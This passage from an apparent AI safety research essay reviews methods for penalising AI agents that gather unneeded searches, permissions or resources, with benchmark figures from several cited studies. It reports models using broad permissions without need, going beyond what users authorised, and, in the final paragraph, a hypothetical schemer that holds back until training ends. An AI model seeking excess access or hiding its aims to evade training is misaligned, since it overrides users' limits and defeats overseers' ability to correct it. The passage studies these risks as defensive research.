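The penalty should apply only to keys the agent doesn't need. If fetching any key in the locked ten-location building reduced the reward by 0.2, a skilled agent would still fetch keys. But a key adds only 0.1 to a beginner's expected reward, so a beginner would learn to leave keys alone and might never learn to open doors.

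There is evidence of a similar problem in language models. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning made models search more and more often, even for questions they had answered earlier in training with fewer searches or none. The paper compared an existing remedy, which includes the number of searches in the reward, with a method that works out how much searching each question needs.

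Their method has the model attempt each question several times with search and several times without. If any attempts without search succeed, the model trains on one of those successes. If only attempts with search succeed, it trains on the successful attempt with the fewest searches. The ordinary reward stays the same. The table shows the results for a small model, Qwen3-4B, on questions that require several pieces of information.

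| Training method | Correct answers | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 45.4% | 3.16 |
| Number of searches built into the reward | 41.3% | 2.06 |
| Training on what each question needs | 46.8% | 2.60 |

Including the number of searches in the reward reduced searching the most, but it also lowered accuracy by about four percentage points. On simpler questions, which usually need one search, accuracy barely fell, so the harm seems to come from discouraging searches the model needs. The new method avoids this, although it counts a lucky guess without searching as evidence that the model didn't need to search.

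Permissions are closer to the resources that worry Ngo and colleagues than searches are. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) built ToolPrivBench, which has 544 scenarios in which a model can choose between three tools with narrow permissions and three with broad ones. Any one of these tools can complete the task, but the narrow ones sometimes return temporary errors. Six of the eleven models tested used a broad tool unnecessarily in more than 30 per cent of scenarios.

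Temporary errors made GPT-5.2 more likely to choose a broad tool. It did so immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. This looks more like trying to finish the task than seeking broad permissions, since the model could have chosen a broad tool at the start.

The researchers then trained three small models, first on examples of good choices and then by reinforcement learning. They gave the highest reward for completing the task with narrow tools and the lowest for using a broad tool without trying a narrow one. After training, Qwen3-8B used broad tools unnecessarily in 27.0 per cent of scenarios, down from 64.9 per cent. The three models' scores on tests of general ability were between 95.8 and 100.2 per cent of their previous scores.

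More general safety training didn't have this effect. Teaching one model to refuse harmful requests reduced its score for harmful behaviour from 41.9 to 6.7 per cent, but its unnecessary use of broad tools rose from 50.4 to 60.7 per cent.

ToolPrivBench doesn't fully test conditional pursuit, because none of its scenarios requires a broad tool. A model that had learned never to use one would get a perfect score. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, included tasks of both kinds. Suggesting a fix for a bug requires only permission to read a file, for example, while copying information into a database also requires permission to write. For each task, they specified how much authority was sufficient in six respects, such as changing data or reading secrets. For each of these, the excess is

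excess = max(authority used − sufficient authority, 0).

The model loses reward only for the excess. This penalty is designed to change which behaviour scores best, unlike potential shaping, which leaves the best behaviour unchanged.

Tu and Tu trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 1,500 tasks and tested it on 500 others. The share of attempts that completed the task without excess authority rose from 64.4 to 98.5 per cent, and the share with excess authority fell from 4.56 to 0.79 per cent. These figures come from the best of three training runs. On a smaller test, the best run scored about 98 per cent and the other two scored about 86 per cent.

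The model also safely completed all 1,020 attempts at types of task it hadn't seen in training, compared with 689 before training. But these tasks used the same general set-up as the training tasks. On ToolPrivBench, the trained model used broad tools unnecessarily in 45.0 per cent of scenarios, compared with 45.2 per cent for the original model. The figure fell to 38.1 per cent after further training on 400 tasks, half modelled on that benchmark.

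We would expect this if the model had learned restraint only in situations that resemble its training. But an instruction to prefer narrow permissions helped the trained model more than the original. With the instruction, the rates were 37.9 and 41.2 per cent. The model may have learned how to limit its authority without learning to recognize when it should do so in an unfamiliar setting.

### Deciding what counts as surplus

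To penalise surplus gathering, designers need to know how much each task requires. But some tasks have more than one minimum set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined permissions published by Google and Microsoft and found multiple minimum sets for 3.2 per cent of tasks using Google's services and about 30 to 33 per cent of tasks using Microsoft Graph. The alternative sets always allowed different operations. If either an east-wing card or a west-wing card would get the robot to its destination, a designer who lists only one as necessary will penalise the robot for reasonably choosing the other.

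The right answer can also change during a task or as the agent improves. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) notes that estimates of the authority a task needs can be too narrow or too broad. *ToolVision* (2026) notes that one model may need a tool to read text in an image when a stronger model could answer directly. It therefore tests the model with and without tools, and encourages tool use only for questions where the tools help. Chen and colleagues repeat a similar comparison throughout training. When they instead used fixed examples from one saved model, accuracy on the harder questions was 45.8 per cent rather than 46.8.

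Money, computing time and access are especially hard to separate from reward because they are useful for so many real tasks. A business project can nearly always benefit a little from a larger budget. Designers can invent tasks with a fixed budget and no benefit from extra money, but if those make up only a tenth of training, extra money will still predict reward in the rest. Making them more common would weaken the link, but training would then look less like the agent's real work.

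A capable agent might also recognise the invented tasks and treat them as exceptions. None of these experiments tests this directly. The closest evidence comes from *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), which studies agents that go beyond what their users authorised. It argues that listing the permitted actions in the prompt spoils the test, because the agent can match its actions to the list instead of working out the limits. Similarly, if a permission list accompanies every training task that penalises excess access, an agent might learn to hold back only when it sees a list.

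All of these methods change the reward for what an agent does in training, so they work best against a simple drive to stockpile, which the agent acts on whenever it gets the chance. The schemer that Mallen and Shlegeris describe would use only the permissions it needed until training ended. It would never incur the penalty, so the penalty would not weaken its desire for power.
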